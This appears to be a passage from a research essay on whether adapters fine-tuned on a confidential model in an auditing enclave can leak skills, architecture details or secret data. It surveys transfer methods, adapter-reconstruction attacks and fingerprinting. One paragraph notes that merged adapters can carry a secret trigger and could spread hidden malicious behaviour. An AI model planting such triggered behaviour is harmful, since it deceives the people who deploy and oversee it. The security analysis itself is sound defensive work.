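Enclaves allow deeper access to a confidential model under tighter control. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), written for Tinfoil, a company that hosts enclaves, describes how this works. The laboratory supplies the weights, the auditor supplies test questions and code, and both get cryptographic proof of which program ran. The weights stay in the enclave, and the auditor receives only the results of a computation that both sides agreed on. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed an evaluation system of this kind that lets auditors record and alter a model's activations, while the enclave restricts and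 monitors the data they export. In a trial with GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion weights, the enclave slowed this inspection by 33% to 38%. McCann-Sayles and Verma don't list fine-tuning among the forms of access. An auditor could take out an adapter trained in such an enclave only if both sides had agreed in advance to treat it as a result.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates each kind of outside access by how much it contributes to risks such as theft of the model. It draws on workshops that RUSI, a British security think tank, held with evaluators, AI companies and security specialists. The paper rates write access, which includes fine-tuning, as the riskiest kind overall. It rates write access high for tampering and for removing safeguards, medium for theft, and not applicable to "capability reconstruction",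 in which an adversary learns enough about how a company built its model to build a similar one. The theft rating covers only the model's own weights, and the paper doesn't discuss adapters that an evaluator might take away.

They recommend, among other controls, a "no-export environment", which would keep adapters and everything else from leaving. But they also expect evaluators to have policies for storing and transporting transcripts of the model's answers, so some text evidently does leave.

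Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define the three levels of access that Hurel and colleagues use. The middle level, which they think companies could offer today, includes fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. The highest level includes fine-tuning with a custom training objective. They warn that an evaluator's datasets and methods for bypassing safeguards could leak, but don't say who should keep the fine-tuned weights. Neither document has a specific rule for how a company should handle a request for an adapter.

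### What each transfer method needs

All transfer methods need the target model, which the researcher has if it is open. The table shows what else each method needs. The activations and outputs columns are blank for methods that need the source model's weights, because anyone with the weights can compute both.

| Method | Adapter file | Source weights | Source activations | Source outputs | Task data |
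|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copying | yes | | | | |
| LoRA-X, ProLoRA, Cross-LoRA, CASA, DART | yes | yes | | | |
| X-Adapter | yes | yes | | | |
| LoRASuite | yes | yes | | | about 100 examples |
| ReLoRA | yes | yes | | | yes |
| CAST | yes | | yes | token probabilities | |
| ORAL | many, from related models | | | | a few examples |
| PorTAL | | training access | | | up to 2,000 examples per task |
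| Trans-LoRA | | | | answers | five examples, plus the full set to train the filter |
| TiTok | | | | answers and token probabilities | five examples |
| New adapter trained on the target | | | | | yes |

Direct copying is the only method that works with just a single adapter file. Researchers often call weight-only translation "data-free", which is easy to misread here. ProLoRA, from *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models*, needs no training data, but it does need the confidential model's weights.

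Cross-LoRA's published equations don't use the source weights, but they amount to copying part of the adapter. The adapter file doesn't contain enough information to determine how the source model's directions correspond to the target's.

The company controls the source model's weights, activations and outputs, but the researcher often controls the task data. With enough of that data, the researcher can train a new adapter on an open model without using anything from the source model.

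### A confidential model built on public weights

Some confidential models may be public ones that a company has trained further. The two base models are then sibling fine-tunes, so the researcher needs only the adapter file and the right public model. In the earlier experiments on siblings, copied adapters usually recovered between a third and all of the native adapter's lift, though a few failed outright.

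Copying adapters between sibling models is reliable enough that some developers depend on it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes LoRA-FP, a method for proving ownership of a model. A developer trains one adapter to give a secret response to a secret trigger, then merges it into other models of the same architecture without retraining it. This fingerprint survives further training and several ways of merging models. The survey points out that someone could spread a hidden malicious behaviour in the same way.

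The adapter file does not contain the company's own changes to the public weights. For example, an adapter trained on legal questions holds a correction for legal questions and none of the company's improvements in mathematics. The adapter could hold part of the company's work if its training target involved that work, as when a researcher trains it to undo some of the company's fine-tuning. The company gives away a usable skill, but mostly one that came from the researcher's data.

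### A confidential model trained separately

If the company pretrained its model from scratch, the adapter file alone is probably of little use. The confidential model is likely to have a different width or number of layers from any open model, in which case the adapter's matrices won't fit. If they do fit, the adapter will load, but it will read from and write to the wrong directions.

Even having the source model's weights would not help much with present methods. Ramp Labs had them when it tested Cross-LoRA within one model family, and it still recovered little of the adapter's gain. When the source model is confidential, its weights are unavailable and the target model usually belongs to a different family.

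A researcher who still has the task data might start training from the copied adapter. This can save time when the two base models are siblings, but nobody seems to have measured whether it helps when they were trained separately.

### Activations or outputs that leave with the adapter

A researcher who also keeps some of the adapted model's outputs can train another model on them. This method, synthetic-data transfer, doesn't use the adapter file, and it has recovered part of the adapter's performance gain even between separately trained model families. A company that confiscates the adapter but lets the researcher keep the transcripts may therefore have taken back the less useful item.

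*VeilTune* (2026) examines protocols for fine-tuning a private adapter on a public model that are meant to keep the adapter from the party supplying the data. The protocols reveal some intermediate values to that party. The researchers tried to rebuild the adapter from these values on RoBERTa-large and counted how often the copy gave the same answer as the original.

On three text-classification tasks, the stronger of the two attacks reached at least 93.9% agreement under every protocol, compared with at most 92.2% for the data owner's own local model. On RTE, which asks whether one text implies another, it reached 82.9% to 93.0%, compared with at most 72.4% for the local model. An attacker who only observed the training could recover the adapter from activations, reaching 99.2% on sentiment classification under one protocol that reveals them. A passive observer learned little or nothing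 from the model's output scores, but an attacker who could influence the training recovered the adapter from them as well.

These figures are probably an upper limit for the confidential case. The attackers had the base model, so they could rebuild the adapter on it. A researcher without the base model would have to train the skill into a different model and would lose some of it.

Activations could also help the researcher translate the adapter file itself. If the enclave releases the confidential model's activations on some ordinary text, the researcher can run an open model on the same text and fit a map between the two sets of activations. Fitting an unrestricted linear map between models of width 4,096 requires activations from at least 4,096 tokens at each layer. At two bytes per number, that is about 34 megabytes per layer and just over a gigabyte for 32 layers, compared with 8 megabytes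 for a rank-8 adapter. But an adapter uses only a few directions, so a partial map fitted on much less data might be enough, and limiting export volume would be weak protection by itself.

The larger obstacle is that such a map may be inaccurate. Even between successive Qwen generations, a linear map captured less than half of the variation in activations. CAST is the closest existing method, but it has not been proven to benefit from the old adapter.

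### A base model that leaks or becomes public later

An adapter that is useless without its base model becomes fully useful once that model is available. Models have leaked under the kind of arrangement that outside researchers rely on. Hurel and colleagues recount that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and that someone then published the full weights on BitTorrent. A company may also release an old model once it has a better one.

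The holder then needs only the adapter file. The holder could also try to move the skill to other models, using the methods that require source weights. If the published version is an earlier or later checkpoint than the one in the enclave, the adapter will probably still mostly work because the two checkpoints are closely related.

A leak of the base model would do far more damage than the adapter. Anyone who has the base model can train adapters on it, so the existing adapter saves them only the cost of the data and the training. The adapter matters more if its training data was scarce or secret, because other people could not easily reproduce it.

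### What the file contains

An adapter reveals part of its base model's design, even if that model is confidential. For example, the matrices in the Tinker tutorial's Qwen3.5-4B adapter have names that identify their layers and dimensions that match the model's. Someone with only this file could work out that the model has 32 layers, a width of 2,560 and two kinds of attention, and could read off the vocabulary size.

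Companies guard the details of a model's architecture. Charnock and colleagues count a model's width among the sensitive facts that evaluators might deduce from its output probabilities, and McCann-Sayles and Verma write that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive. Renaming the layers would hide some of these details, but the length of the rows in the adapter's A matrix would still reveal the width.

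The rows of A also contain a little information about the model's activations, but the adapter file is far too small to contain a copy of the model.

An adapter is a small file, so it is surprising that it can teach a model a substantial skill. One explanation is that the base model already has most of the ability and the adapter only brings it out. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, November 2026) presents the strongest evidence so far for this view.

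They began by splitting an adapter's correction into two parts. If z is the activation that reaches a weight matrix and μ is its average over many inputs, then

ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

The first part is the same for every input, and the second varies. They trained rank-8 adapters for 17 tasks on 18 models, then deleted one part or the other. The adapters kept 85% of their gain on average with only the constant part, and 61% with only the varying part. The figures sum to more than 100% because on many tasks either part alone produces most of the gain.

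Next they trained the constant part directly. Their "shift adapter" is one vector per layer, which the model adds to its activations at every position, whatever the input. For Qwen2.5-1.5B it has 43,008 parameters, compared with 9.2 million for the rank-8 LoRA. Averaged over all tasks and models, accuracy was 0.620 with no adapter, 0.745 with the LoRA and 0.746 with the shift adapter. Training every weight in the model gave a lower accuracy than either adapter, 0.718.

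A vector that is the same for every question can't contain the answers to particular questions. The differences between answers must come from the frozen model, so Gröger and colleagues conclude that the model already had the expertise and the vector only activated it.

### How far adapters only bring out existing skills

The 17 tasks favour that conclusion. In all of them the model chooses among a fixed set of answers or labels, so part of the gain comes from learning the required answer format. The clearest case is DBpedia, which asks for the topic of an encyclopedia article. The unadapted models averaged 0.511 and the adapted ones 0.985, but the unadapted models could very likely already tell a company from an athlete. None of the tasks requires a long written solution or a working program.

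Gröger and colleagues also looked for things that a constant vector could not do, and found several:

| Test | One vector per layer | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks, average accuracy (0.620 with no adapter) | 0.746 | 0.745 |
| Entries recalled from an arbitrary table of 500 | 23% | 95% |
| Number of vowels modulo 3, Llama-3.2-3B (chance is 0.33) | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Writing systems produced, of 42, by a barely trained OLMo-2-7B | 7–8 | 40–42 |
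| Writing systems produced, of 42, by OLMo-2-7B after more pretraining | 38–41 | 42 |

The table of 500 entries pairs keys with unrelated words, so pretraining could not supply the answers. A shift adapter can store about 200 entries, and a LoRA many more. Both recalled only entries they had trained on. When the training data covered 8 of the 26 keys, they answered almost nothing about the other 18.

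The base model doesn't compute the vowel-count rule. Gröger and colleagues checked this beforehand by trying to read the answer from the unadapted model's activations, with results near chance. The shift adapter also stayed near chance. A rank-64 LoRA did better, but still poorly.

In the last two rows, the behaviour is answering in a particular non-Latin script, such as Thai. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, OLMo-2-7B could not do this when asked. A constant vector seldom helped, but a LoRA taught it nearly every script. By 105 billion tokens, both methods worked. So a LoRA can teach a weak model a skill, whereas in a stronger model it only has to bring out a skill that is already there.

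*Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)* (2026) describes a possible counterexample at larger scale. Its researchers trained adapters on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for synthetic languages, using code they had automatically translated from existing collections. A base model can't have learned an invented language in pretraining, so the adapter must store at least some of the language's rules. The general ability to program would still come from the base model.

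The evidence suggests that for short answers on familiar subjects, adapters mostly bring out what the base model can already do. They also store a limited amount of new content and can add simple rules, especially to weak models. Skills such as writing long mathematical solutions remain largely untested in this way.

To the extent that an adapter only brings out skill its base model already has, the valuable part, the skill itself, stays in the confidential model. For example, a researcher might train an adapter that makes a very capable confidential model good at finding software bugs. Even a perfect translation of that adapter would do little for an open model with little underlying skill at finding bugs.

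Copying the vector unchanged would be even worse. When Gröger and colleagues rotated their trained vectors, the vectors kept at least 90% of the gain after a rotation of 34 degrees and half after 50 degrees. A random rotation in high dimensions turns a vector by nearly 90 degrees, so a vector from a separately trained model should do nothing useful, even though it only has to write in the right direction and doesn't have to read anything.

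The researcher may also be able to replace the adapter with little effort. On simple behaviours, such as answering in French or in the voice of a pirate, shift adapters trained on 32 examples achieved 83% of the gain from training on 80, and those trained on 8 achieved 59%. Someone who remembers what the adapter was for could write 32 examples in an afternoon.

Gröger and colleagues trained a vector for each of 75 behaviours on 14 models and compared how the vectors lie relative to one another. The arrangements were similar even between different model families, with a correlation of 0.64, and more capable models agreed more closely. Relative positions don't depend on a model's coordinates, so a large collection of adapters from one confidential model could reveal more than any single file about how its activations correspond to an open model's. Gröger and colleagues did not try to move a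 vector between models, so it is unknown whether this would be enough to translate between them.

### The comparison with an adapter trained on the same data

Recovered lift, the metric used so far, measures how well a transfer method works. It is less suitable for deciding whether an exported file is valuable, because the researcher can usually train an adapter on an open model with the same data that trained the one on the confidential model.

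Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an open model gets these scores on the researcher's task:

| Open model with | Score |
|---|---|
| no adapter | 50 |
| the adapter transferred from the confidential model | 58 |
| a new adapter trained on the same data | 70 |
| a new adapter trained on the same data, starting from the transferred one | 71 |

The added value of the adapter file is the best score a researcher could reach with it minus the best score they could reach without it. Here that is 71 minus 70, or one point, even though the transferred adapter has a recovered lift of 40%.

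The added value can't fall below zero, since the researcher can always ignore the file. It rises when the researcher has worse options without the file. If the researcher had to delete the data on leaving the enclave, the best score without the file would be 50 and the added value would be 8. The added value also rises if the data was expensive, or if training on it takes more computing power than the researcher has.

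The researcher and the company may also want different measurements. The researcher might be glad of an adapter that saves a week of training. A company worried about spreading a dangerous skill needs to know only whether the adapter lets someone do what they otherwise couldn't, and most adapters trained on the researcher's own data probably don't.

The comparison is fair only if the new adapter is good. Almost any transferred adapter would look valuable compared with the native adapters that made Ruan and colleagues' models worse at mathematics.

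### Training data written by the confidential model

The argument changes if the confidential model wrote the training data. A researcher might train an adapter on its worked solutions to difficult problems, and these solutions could be better than anything available outside.

If the researcher may take the confidential model's text home, they again barely need the adapter. Suppose an open model scores 79 on the invented task above after training on the confidential model's solutions, and 70 after training on human-written data. The researcher then gains 9 points from the confidential model through its text alone. Training on such text is a form of distillation, which companies already worry about. Hurel and colleagues treat distillation as a way to steal a model, and cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. They recommend that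 contracts ban collecting data for distillation during an evaluation.

If the text has to stay in the enclave, its content can leave only through the adapter. The adapter would still be of little use on a separately trained open model. If it scored 61 there, the researcher would do better to train on human-written data and score 70. On a public sibling of the confidential model, the adapter might score 77, which is 7 points more than the researcher could get any other way. Of the situations considered here, this one gives a company the most reason to refuse an export even though its weights are safe.

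An adapter can also memorise its training data. If a LoRA can recall 95% of a 500-entry table, it can presumably store names, figures or short passages from confidential documents. Gröger and colleagues found that the model returned a table entry only when it also received the vector that makes it look entries up. The memorised data would therefore probably be unreadable on an unrelated open model, but it would become readable if the base model leaked. A company should treat an adapter trained on its secrets as something that could later disclose them.

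### An experiment that would settle the question

No one appears to have published an experiment that trained an adapter on a confidential model and tested how well it worked on open ones. The closest proposal, in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025), is to do the reverse by training an adapter on an open model and attaching it to a closed one, so that the company that owns the model never sees the data and the data's owner never sees the model. The adapter, which is not a LoRA, takes as input a summary of the model's attention patterns, which the paper finds to be similar across models, so it avoids the problem of mismatched coordinates. The company would have to compute this summary inside its own model.

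Researchers could test this directly by treating an open model as confidential. One team would train adapters on it, and a second team, without access to its weights, would try to use them on other models. The adapters should cover different skills, including giving short answers, writing working programs and recalling facts invented for the test. The target models should include a sibling of the source model, a separately trained model with the same matrix shapes, and a weaker model.

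The second team would try each adapter with only the file, with the file and a sample of the source model's activations, and with only the source model's answers. It would compare each result with new adapters trained on 8, 32 and a few hundred examples from the same data, and on the full set. The number of examples at which the file stops helping would show how much training data it can replace.

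The test would also need two controls that the CAST and *LoRASuite* experiments lacked, a random adapter of the same size and an adapter for an unrelated task. Because a file may add only about a point, the team should test every adapter on the same several thousand questions and use several training runs.

If the adapter file alone didn't help on separately trained models, however many examples were available, a company that pretrained its own model could release adapters with little concern about giving away the skill they contain, though they would still reveal the model's architecture. If the file helped when only 8 or 32 examples were available, the company would have to consider how easily outsiders could get such examples.

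Experiments with an open stand-in can't show what happens when the source model is far more capable than any open one. To test that case, a company would have to repeat the experiment with its own model. It could run the whole comparison internally and publish only the scores.
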